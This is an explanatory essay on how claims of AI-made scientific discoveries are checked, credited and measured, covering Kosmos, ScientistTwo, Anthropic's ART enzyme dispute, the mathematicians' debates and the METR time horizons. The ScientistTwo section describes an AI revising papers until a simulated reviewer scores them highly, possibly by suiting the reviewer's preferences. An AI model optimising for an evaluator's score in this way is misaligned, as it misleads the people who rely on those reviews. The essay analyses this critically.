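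That would give Rodriques a closed loop for one kind of experiment on one kind of cell. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine. To discover a treatment for Parkinson's disease on its own, an AI would probably have to move between cells, animals and patients, and recognise when a surprise in one of them called for a different kind of experiment, which none of these five systems has done.

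## How are an AI's claimed discoveries checked?

Checking an AI's claimed discovery means finding out whether it is true, whether it is new, and whether the AI made it. A claim can pass one of these checks and fail another. Google's Co-Scientist correctly explained how pieces of DNA spread between bacteria, but a research group already had the explanation. A company could also credit its AI with a true and new result without disclosing that an expert had supplied the decisive idea.

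In mathematics, a proof checker can often settle whether a claim is true. Other fields usually rely on tests that are sometimes wrong, and the errors add up quickly when an AI proposes thousands of hypotheses.

### Why most positive results can be false

Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1 percent are true. A test catches 80 percent of the true ones and wrongly passes 5 percent of the false ones. It therefore passes 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and 495 of the 9,900 false ones:

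80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 0.14

Only about 14 percent of the "discoveries" are real, although the test gives the right answer for about 95 percent of the hypotheses. There are so many false hypotheses that even a small share of them outnumbers the true ones. Repeating the test on everything that passed helps enormously:

| Stage | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
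| Proposed | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After the first test | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| After one repeat | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| After two repeats | 51 | 1 | 98% |

This works only if the repeats are independent, so running the same software on the same data again wouldn't count. Each repeat also rejects a fifth of the remaining true hypotheses, and after two repeats nearly half of all the true hypotheses are gone.

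Producing hypotheses faster doesn't change these percentages, but it lengthens the queue for checking. Suppose the first test is a computer analysis, and a laboratory that can run 100 experiments a week does the repeat tests. If the AI proposes 10,000 hypotheses a week, 575 pass the first test and join the queue. The laboratory tests 100 of them, of which about 14 are true, and confirms 11 true ones and four false ones. If the AI proposes 100,000 a week, 5,750 join the queue, but the laboratory still confirms about 11 true ones.

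Better hypotheses would help much more than extra ones. If 5 percent of the hypotheses were true before any testing, the same laboratory would confirm about 37 true ones a week. A larger pool also helps if the first test can rank the candidates, because the laboratory can then start with the strongest. FutureHouse did something like this when it tested only Robin's highest-ranked drugs in cells. But even with a perfect ranking, this laboratory could confirm at most 80 true hypotheses a week.

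### The accuracy of Kosmos

Edison Scientific, Rodriques's startup, has measured how often its own system, Kosmos, is right. A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset. Its agents then analyse the data and read papers in parallel for up to 12 hours. The software keeps a shared record of their findings and uses it to plan the next tasks. In an average run, the agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports cites a paper or the analysis behind it.

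For *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), experts checked 102 statements from three of these reports. They redid the analysis or searched the literature themselves, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below follow from the published percentages and the total:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
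| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The low score for synthesis matters most, because that is where a report explains what its results mean. With only 19 statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 percent. Errors also accumulate along an argument. If a conclusion depends on two analyses, one fact from the literature and one piece of synthesis, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

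0.855² × 0.821 × 0.579 ≈ 0.35

One of the Kosmos runs shows how a good analysis can lead to a doubtful interpretation. It used measurements from mice whose brains had been cooled to protect them from injury. In the cooled brains, Kosmos found less of some raw materials for nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) but more of the finished nucleotides. Its estimates of these changes almost exactly matched those of the scientists who collected the data. Kosmos concluded that the cells were recycling old material rather than making nucleotides from scratch. But as Mitchener and colleagues themselves point out, the data recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, and ruling out new production would require measuring how fast the cells made nucleotides.

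The experts' check could also have missed errors that a new experiment could have exposed. A statement counted as accurate if an expert got the same answer from the same data, so a fault in the original measurements could have misled both the AI and the expert.

Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours to do one data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. At that pace, an expert would need about 700 hours, or four months of work, to redo the 166 analyses and reread the 1,500 papers in an average run, which Kosmos finished in half a day. The citations let a reader check only the statements that a conclusion depends on, which is much more practical. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than these figures from November 2025 suggest.

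### What reviewers can judge

Scientific journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a manuscript and advise whether to accept it. King notes that Sakana's The AI Scientist, the machine-learning research system that Lu and colleagues described in Nature in 2026, simulates peer review of its own manuscripts.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada et al., 2025) describes how Sakana also tested a later version of the system with real reviewers. The team picked three papers the system had written and, with the organisers' agreement, submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which was good enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it before publication as planned. The other two did not reach that standard.

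This was a real achievement, but workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The workshop collected negative and surprising results, so a paper could succeed there by describing an idea that hadn't worked. People had also selected the three papers from a larger batch, so one success in three overstates the system's usual quality.

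ScientistTwo, a Google system from September 2026, has more impressive results but a weaker kind of review. It starts from a problem tackled in a published machine-learning paper, looks for weaknesses in the existing method, and tests its own ideas first on part of a benchmark and then on all of it. It then removes components one at a time to see which produce the improvement. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *ScientistTwo* that the system beat the published method on 86 of 107 papers, with an average relative improvement of 25.2 percent.

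AI reviewers rated the manuscripts. One of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, gave ScientistTwo's papers a higher average score than papers that had been accepted at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. Using the same reviewer for both groups makes the comparison fairer. But if a program gives too much credit for tidy prose or a long list of experiments, AI-written papers may still have an advantage, because they may have more of both. Scores can also differ between AI reviewers. The Stanford program gave 6.5 to one paper that Nam and colleagues present as a case study, while another program, ScholarPeer, gave it 8.0.

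ScientistTwo also revises its papers in response to a simulated reviewer until the score is high enough. Some revisions improve the paper, because the system runs extra experiments to answer criticisms, but others may just suit the reviewer's preferences. If a weak paper has a 20 percent chance of passing an erratic reviewer in each round, its chance of passing at least once in five rounds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The outside AI reviewers weren't part of this loop, but they may well have similar preferences.

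An AI reviewer that only reads a manuscript can't tell whether the code produced the reported results. A high rating from it is therefore poor evidence that the results are true, though it is decent evidence that the manuscript is clear, complete and similar to papers that conferences accept. Human reviewers seldom rerun experiments either, so The AI Scientist's success at the workshop has the same limitation.

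ScientistTwo's benchmark results are better evidence than its review scores, since anyone with the code can rerun them. But the system tries many ideas and keeps those that beat the published method on the full benchmark, so part of the 25.2 percent may be luck. Testing the winning methods on data not used to choose them would show how much of it is.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of regularly spaced DNA repeats. Similar repeats in bacteria were the first sign of CRISPR, the defence system that scientists later turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

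*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents could open new tasks. In 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, they found about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to review. One agent found the lead on ART while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, when it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before writing this up, the agent counted the repeats and checked whether any known system or published paper matched them.

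It seems fairly certain that the repeats exist. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the phage copies them into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on one phage, these made up as much as 8 percent of its RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably do something. But nobody has shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), still described the function as unknown when it was last modified on 28 October.

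Some biologists think that means there isn't much of a discovery yet. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, cites a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. CRISPR's history supports this view. Researchers in Japan noticed its repeats in 1987, but it took about twenty years to show that they were part of an immune system, and the 2020 Nobel Prize went to the scientists who had turned that system into a tool.

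### Who found it first?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which collects statements from both sides. The team first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large phages, and nicknamed them "jumbotrons". It had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. The team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and in doing so shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre said Claude's finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

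Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models, and has stopped using Claude.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude was not trained on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. It had already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase itself. By convention, the first group to publish gets the credit, which favours Anthropic, but scientists can still say that the finding was familiar to them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems".

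Judging by Shipman's remark, several groups of people found ART without help from the Copenhagen team. This makes it easier to believe that Claude did too, but it also makes doing so less impressive.

Rediscovering a known result can still count as evidence in a forecast about what AI can do. The developers of Kosmos tested it on data behind findings that their collaborators had not yet published, or that had appeared after the training of its language models ended, and it reached the same conclusions. This is good evidence of ability because the models could not have read the answers. Outsiders can be less certain about ART because of the Copenhagen team's conversations with Claude.

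How much humans contributed is also unclear. Anthropic said its scientists' part was "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work", while Amodei said that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search without human intervention, followed by a phase in which the researchers directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. These accounts are compatible if "finding" ART means only noticing the repeats, but conflict if it also means working out which features of the system were important.

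### Records that could settle it

Yoon and colleagues point to the session transcripts, which show Claude recognising the repeats in the DNA sequence, and they traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is quite strong evidence of how Claude noticed the pattern, but weaker evidence of why an agent was looking at that stretch of DNA, because a model's written reasoning may leave out something it absorbed in training.

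Several other records would help:

- **The training data.** An outside auditor could search it for the Copenhagen team's conversations, including the nickname "jumbotron" and the enzymes' sequences. At present, outsiders have only Anthropic's assurance that no user conversations are there.
- **Access logs.** These would show whether anyone on the biology team had opened the conversations.
- **Every prompt and every run.** If scientists had tried twenty briefs before one led to ART, their contribution would be larger than the successful transcript suggests.
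- **The Copenhagen team's dated files.** Its notes and its saved conversations with Claude would show what it knew, when it knew it, and exactly what it had shared.

Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model trained before the team's first relevant conversation. If that model found ART from the same brief, a leak through training could not explain the discovery. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be less capable.

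Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository where people would register every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it. The dates would help settle who had an idea first, and the full list would show how many hypotheses had failed. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a positive result came from a handful of hypotheses or from 10,000. Researchers who want to keep an idea secret could instead register a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but anyone who later sees the document can confirm that it matches. If the Copenhagen team had registered a hash in 2025, it could now prove what it had written about the repeats by then, though not whether Claude had learned of it.

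## Who decides that a discovery matters?

Dated files could prove that the Copenhagen team noticed ART's repeats before Claude did, but not that the repeats matter. On one view, a finding becomes an important discovery only when other researchers accept it and build on it. On another, its importance lies in what it explains or makes possible, whether or not anyone has noticed. If an AI found something in 2028 that people first recognised as important in 2050, the great discovery would date from 2050 on the first view and from 2028 on the second.

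### Seeing something and knowing what it is

Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that a discovery is usually a process, because someone has to find out both that a thing exists and what it is. His main example was oxygen. Joseph Priestley isolated the gas in 1774 but thought it was air without phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had recognised it as a distinct gas, though he believed it contained a substance of heat, which doesn't exist either. Kuhn would say only that oxygen was discovered between 1774 and 1777, or shortly afterwards.

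*Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) tested this account on the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024 and found 33 awards for discovering a new kind of thing or a new property of one. In some cases, such as the first planet found around another sun, researchers saw something surprising and then worked out what it was. In others, such as the Higgs boson, the theory came first.

| | Observed first | Predicted first |
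|---|---|---|
| Awards | 19 | 14 |
| Median years between observation and explanation | 1 | 38 |
| Median years from having both to the prize | 15.5 | 7 |
| Nobel documents call it revolutionary | 14 | 7 |
| Prize went only to experimenters | 12 | 9 |
| Prize went only to theorists | 5 | 3 |
| Prize went to both | 2 | 2 |

In 32 of the 33 cases, somebody had an at least partly correct explanation before the committee gave the prize. The exception was high-temperature superconductivity, which won in 1987, a year after its discovery. This is good evidence that the physics committee treats understanding as part of a discovery. The sample can't show that recognition is also part of a discovery, because every finding in it had won a Nobel.

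By this standard, some of AI's best-known scientific results are incomplete. ART is an observation that nobody can yet explain, and the theory of quantum gravity that GPT-6 Astra helped to write has no observations to support it. If people confirm an AI's theory, the committee can honour only the experimenters, as it did for nine of the 14 predicted discoveries, and avoid deciding what the AI deserves.

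### Does recognition make it a discovery?

The sociologist Augustine Brannigan went further than Kuhn in *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981). Brannigan argued that people call an achievement a discovery only if their community regards it as true, new, relevant to its questions and the product of deliberate research.

Brannigan's best-known case is Gregor Mendel, who published his experiments on peas in 1866. Biologists took little notice for 34 years. Brannigan thought that Mendel's contemporaries had read the paper correctly, as a contribution to research on plant hybrids, whereas the usual explanation is that Mendel was ahead of his time. The paper became the discovery of the laws of heredity in 1900, when botanists who had obtained similar results were arguing about who came first.

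Brannigan explains convincingly how Mendel got the credit, but his account makes it hard to say that biologists overlooked anything. Peas inherited their colour in the same way before 1900 as after, and anyone who had seen what Mendel's ratios implied could have started genetics decades earlier. His paper was therefore already important when biologists missed it.

Dan Shechtman's quasicrystals are a better test because the resistance was open and the objections were good. In April 1982 he fired electrons at a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese, and the resulting pattern of spots had five-fold symmetry. Crystallographers had a proof that no crystal could do this. Take two neighbouring atoms in a repeating pattern, separated by the shortest repeat distance, a. If turning the pattern by an angle θ leaves it unchanged, then swinging each atom around the other by θ, in opposite directions,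 must land on two more atoms. The distance between those two is

a(1 − 2 cos θ)

and it has to be a whole multiple of a. For four-fold symmetry (θ = 90°) it is exactly a, which is fine. For five-fold symmetry (θ = 72°) it is 0.38a, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, and Lean would accept it. The mistake was to assume that every crystal repeats. Shechtman's alloy was orderly but never repeated, so the theorem didn't apply to it. Critics also argued that the alloy could be several normal crystals growing together, which can imitate five-fold symmetry. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, defended a version of this explanation until his death in 1994.

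Shechtman and three colleagues published the result in late 1984. Within weeks, Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of how such a solid could exist. Later in the decade, larger samples that were good enough for X-rays persuaded many of the remaining doubters. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal. The prize came in 2011, 29 years after the observation and 27 years after the theory.

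Kuhn's account fits this case well, since the observation came in 1982 and the explanation in 1984. The recognition view doesn't fit well because it can't easily explain what Pauling was wrong about. If the alloy became important only when crystallographers accepted it, then those who rejected it in 1985 weren't overlooking anything important.

The opposing view explains the Pauling case correctly but would have been little use in 1983, when an important anomaly looked just like an unimportant one. It also still relies partly on people's judgement. Quasicrystals have had fairly modest practical uses, and the Academy rewarded them mainly for changing how chemists think about solids, which somebody had to decide was worth a Nobel. On balance, it seems that a finding's truth and consequences don't depend on recognition, but that people learn of its importance through recognition, and that many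 of the consequences never happen without it.

### The Fields medallists' statement

In mathematics, a proof that settled a famous problem used to be almost certainly important. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, argued that this is no longer true. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026).

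The medallists accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, and that AI could speed up real mathematical understanding. They object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. Companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or cited the earlier work behind them.

The medallists argue that famous problems were landmarks, and that solving one used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years giving talks and simplifying the work until the ideas were clear enough for a student's textbook. They say understanding was always the aim and solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for it. An AI can supply the solution without this process, and the medallists fear that producing such results ever faster "could destroy fertile ground".

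Several signatories had not previously been hostile to AI. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed.

The claim about the proxy seems right, and it matters for the forecasts. Before 2026, a proof of a famous conjecture was good evidence that its author had ideas other people could use. It is weaker evidence now, at least until someone has extracted the ideas. The claim about fertile ground is less certain. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

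0, 1, 8, 27, 64 → 1, 7, 19, 37 → 6, 12, 18 → 6, 6

He noticed that repeated differences of nth powers always end in the constant n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6), which helped him years later. Gowers tells the story to support the medallists' point that people learn from problems they fail to solve. But he had started with cubes, a case Leonhard Euler had settled about 200 years earlier. A solved problem can evidently still teach a student who hasn't looked up the answer. Professional mathematicians are worse off, because solving it again won't get them a job.

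### Mathematicians who disagree

Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He declined to sign the statement because he thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he didn't want to tell the second group, which includes him, that their temperament is wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 medallist who also didn't sign, most loves being the first to solve hard problems. The point that mathematicians have different motives is a fair correction to the statement, but it isn't reassuring, because someone who values being first has more to lose to AI than someone who wants to understand the answer.

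Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two other replies. Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher who first posted his reply on X, argues that understanding has always been selective. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He adds that finding longitude was once a celebrated problem, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it.

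The longitude comparison works for people who need only the answer, such as a ship's captain, who doesn't have to understand satellites. It works less well for a mathematician who wants to know what to try next, unless AI takes over that job too.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the aim but finds the statement naive. Universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish, so Doğan thinks it is odd to blame machines for producing papers efficiently. Doğan also thinks 25 Fields medallists wasted a rare chance to demand different rewards. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis similarly describes mathematicians complaining in private that their profession is obsessed with who proved a theorem first, when much of the hard work is making sense of existing results.

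In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have given it for a new proof. That would reward the work that AI's proofs have made scarce, though it would last only as long as people explain better than machines. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford takes the position furthest from the medallists', arguing that the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries.

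On 26 October OpenAI wrote that it was changing how it releases results in response to feedback from academics. The outside experts who acted as "shepherds" for its three new results recommended three different ways of releasing them. By describing its manuscripts as raw data, OpenAI more or less conceded that a proof alone doesn't amount to understanding, though it wasn't answering the medallists directly and didn't stop working on famous problems.

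### Whose name goes on the paper?

Credit had become an issue months earlier. On 2 June, 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and thousands have signed. The researchers want credit and responsibility to stay with people, because every AI result draws on the work of many mathematicians whom the model may not cite. They also want authors to disclose their tools, and companies to stop treating press releases and blog posts as a substitute for peer review. In Scientific American, Jim Portegies, who convened the group, gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. The company announced in 2024 that the system had solved three hard competition problems, but more than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published the methods.

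Every choice of names has a drawback. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis carried only Levent Alpöge's name, readers could think that he had the ideas he attributes to Claude. Adding Claude's name would show more accurately where the ideas came from, but Claude can't answer for a mistake as an author should. A company that signed as the author could, but readers wouldn't know from its name which people had helped or how much. Bachman adds in *The Leiden Declaration* that AI proofs will probably multiply faster than human ones, so human credit may inevitably be diluted whatever the rules are.

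A detailed account of who did what would help more than any choice of author names. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require one. He begins the essay by listing what he used GPT-5.6 Sol for, including finding words he couldn't remember. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes going through a week of new papers in two fields to see what authors disclosed, and politely reminding some of them of their responsibility to report their methods. Until such accounts are standard, whether an AI is listed as an author is poor evidence of whether a discovery was autonomous.

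### Too many papers to read

If people learn which discoveries matter through recognition, someone must have time to read the papers. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where physicists and mathematicians post most of their papers, limited each submitter to two a month. AI has made papers easy to write, but refereeing them still takes time and effort, as noted in the introduction to Kretschmer's essay.

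The cap of two papers a month limits prolific individuals but not the total number of papers, because any number of people can submit. One submitter would need 15 and a half years to post the 372 results in OpenAI's early October collection as separate papers. The cap also applies equally to good and bad papers, so it saves moderators some work but doesn't help readers choose what to read.

Some evidence from before the AI boom suggests that discoveries are recognized more slowly when many papers are published. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that when a field publishes more papers a year, a disproportionate share of citations goes to papers that are already famous, and new papers become less likely ever to become famous. This is a correlation, and citations are an imperfect measure of importance, but we would expect this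 pattern if busy readers rely on papers they already know.

The delay probably won't affect all discoveries equally. The Riemann proof got immediate attention because mathematicians had agreed for over a century that the problem mattered. A strange result that answers no existing question lacks that advantage. In Schindler's data, surprising discoveries already took about twice as long as predicted ones to win a prize, counting from when scientists had both observed and explained them. If an AI discovered something as unexpected as quasicrystals, few people might read its paper, and those who did would have good reason to suspect an artefact.

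AI could also help with the reading. It can check proofs, search for earlier work and draft explanations, as three AI systems did for the guide to the Riemann proof. It could pick out promising papers too, provided it hasn't learned to judge them by citations alone.

### Can an AI certify its own discovery?

An AI couldn't decide on its own that its discovery matters, but neither could Shechtman. He could repeat the measurement, publish it, answer objections and look for someone with a theory, and an AI could in principle do all of this. The need for recognition therefore doesn't show that AI can't make great discoveries. Even Brannigan's account allows a machine to make one, since a community can treat any finding as a discovery if its members choose to. The Leiden group would deny the machine credit, but it could still accept that the result is important.

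Judging whether a discovery matters is harder in a community made up mostly of AI systems. Clark imagines a billion virtual scientists, and they could read, cite and praise one another's papers without any person taking part. Anthropic already has a paper in which only AI readers judged whether the formal proof matched the written one. If the readers are copies of one model, their agreement adds little to a single opinion. Their agreement would be better evidence that a discovery matters if they regularly picked out results that later held up in a laboratory, or that human mathematicians found useful for their own problems.

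## How can progress toward these forecasts be measured?

People can track progress toward these forecasts by judging the discoveries that AI has already made or helped to make, and by measuring the abilities that ought to lead to bigger ones. Waiting for a Nobel Prize would usually take decades, and praise from other AI systems would be poor evidence of progress.

### Seven criteria for a discovery

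King would judge a claim to have met the Nobel Turing Challenge by seven criteria:

- Genuine novelty: nobody knew the main idea before. The search for earlier work should include patents and databases, since an idea isn't new just because the evaluator hasn't heard of it.
- Causal machine contribution: the system supplied the decisive idea and did not just retrieve it.
- Documented autonomy: a log shows who made each scientific decision.
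- Compelling evidence: an experiment, an observation or a proof supports the claim.
- Independent verification: other people get the same result, preferably with different equipment, because a robot can repeat its own error very precisely.
- Faithful communication: the result comes with its limitations and with an explanation that reflects how the system reached it.
- Repeatability across problems: the system can do it again on a different problem.

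King wrote in August 2026, before the CRISPR-like system (ART) and the Riemann proof. The verdicts below apply his criteria to ART, the Riemann proof, Adam and AlphaFold. For AlphaFold, they cover the structures it predicted, because people invented the method that won the prize.

| | AlphaFold | Adam | ART | Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine novelty | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Yes |
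| Causal machine contribution | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, shared with Alpöge |
| Documented autonomy | Low | Yes, level 3 | Accounts differ | Partly |
| Compelling evidence | Yes | Mostly | For the repeats, not for a function | Yes |
| Independent verification | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Faithful communication | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Not yet |
| Repeatability across problems | Only protein structures | Only yeast genes | Not shown | Yes, in mathematics |

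None of the four passes every test. The Riemann proof comes closest, and it is weakest on communication. King requires more than a fluent explanation. He uses a standard from the computer scientist Donald Michie, under which people who study a machine's explanation must then do measurably better than they could with the data alone. In a 2018 experiment that King cites, people couldn't reliably work out a rule from examples, but they could apply it to new cases once they had a program's learned definition. A similar test for the Riemann proof would be whether number theorists who have worked through an explanation of it can prove something they couldn't prove before.

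The seven criteria leave out importance, which King judges separately. Adam does fairly well on them with findings that are not Nobel-level, so a system could improve on all seven for years without getting closer to the discoveries in the forecasts.

King also gives more weight to a discovery if somebody recorded the question, the information given to the system and the human contributions before anyone knew the answer. The Riemann hypothesis had been on record since 1859, and the protein contest CASP set AlphaFold's targets in advance. Rediscovering a known law is much weaker evidence, since the answer may have been in the training data.

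### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which makes it cheap to run and easy to compare between models. These are some of the hardest ones relevant to research:

| Test | Task | Best score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics | 49 correct |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many disciplines | 67.7%, with tools |
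| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | 295 hard mathematics problems | About 94% |
| TasteVal | Picking experiments for eight AI research tasks | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt |

Clark's comparisons with earlier scores are imperfect. EconoTimes notes that the model that scored 67.7 percent could use tools, so its score isn't comparable with those of models that couldn't. The 94 percent score comes from a revised version of FrontierMath and excludes a separate fourth tier of 43 problems. TheoPhysEval can measure little further progress. Its problems cost less than $3 each on average to solve, and a model much better at physics than GPT-6 Astra could score only one point more.

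Bisht and colleagues criticise most scientific benchmarks for rewarding single predictions, often on tasks whose answers may have leaked into the training data. A model could predict very accurately how well battery materials conduct ions and still be unable to get a new material made or interpret measurements of it. TheoPhysEval avoids this leakage by using unpublished problems, but it still scores only final answers. Its organisers caution that success on assigned problems has not yet led to new advances in theoretical physics by AI agents.

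Some newer tests are closer to research. In Science-Gym, which King describes, an agent has to choose experiments before it can infer an equation. The Livermore heating test gives the agent a simulator that may leave out real physics. King would also like testers to contaminate samples, remove data and let instruments drift out of calibration, to see whether the system notices. That would be a good test of whether agents ignore evidence, as Ríos-García and colleagues found they often did, though the testers would still choose the question.

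### The length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. For each AI, they then fit a logistic curve that relates this time to the AI's chance of success. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

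where t is the human's time and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task that the AI completes half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling continued, the horizon would be about 75 hours at the end of April 2027 and about 180 working years at the end of 2030, which would make even Rodriques's forecast look modest.

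The trend is based on a 50 percent success rate, a low standard for research in which each step depends on the last. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80 percent chance of success on tasks of just under seven hours, and a 99 percent chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

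The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but it could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

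Real work seems to be harder for AI than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a broader index of benchmark scores, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But a large gap is consistent with how often OpenAI's own agents needed human help.

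For the Nobel forecasts, the time horizon's most important omission is work that nobody can score quickly. METR has started to test some of this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may close. Even then, the horizon would still mostly measure work on a computer rather than in a laboratory.

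### Could an AI have discovered relativity?

Demis Hassabis has asked whether an AI could get from the physics of 1900 to special relativity, which is one version of what is often called the Einstein test. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) credit him with another version, in which the AI's knowledge stops in 1911 and it has to find general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Testers would keep the theory out of the training text, supply observations from before relativity and some consistency requirements, and see whether the model came up with principles like Einstein's.

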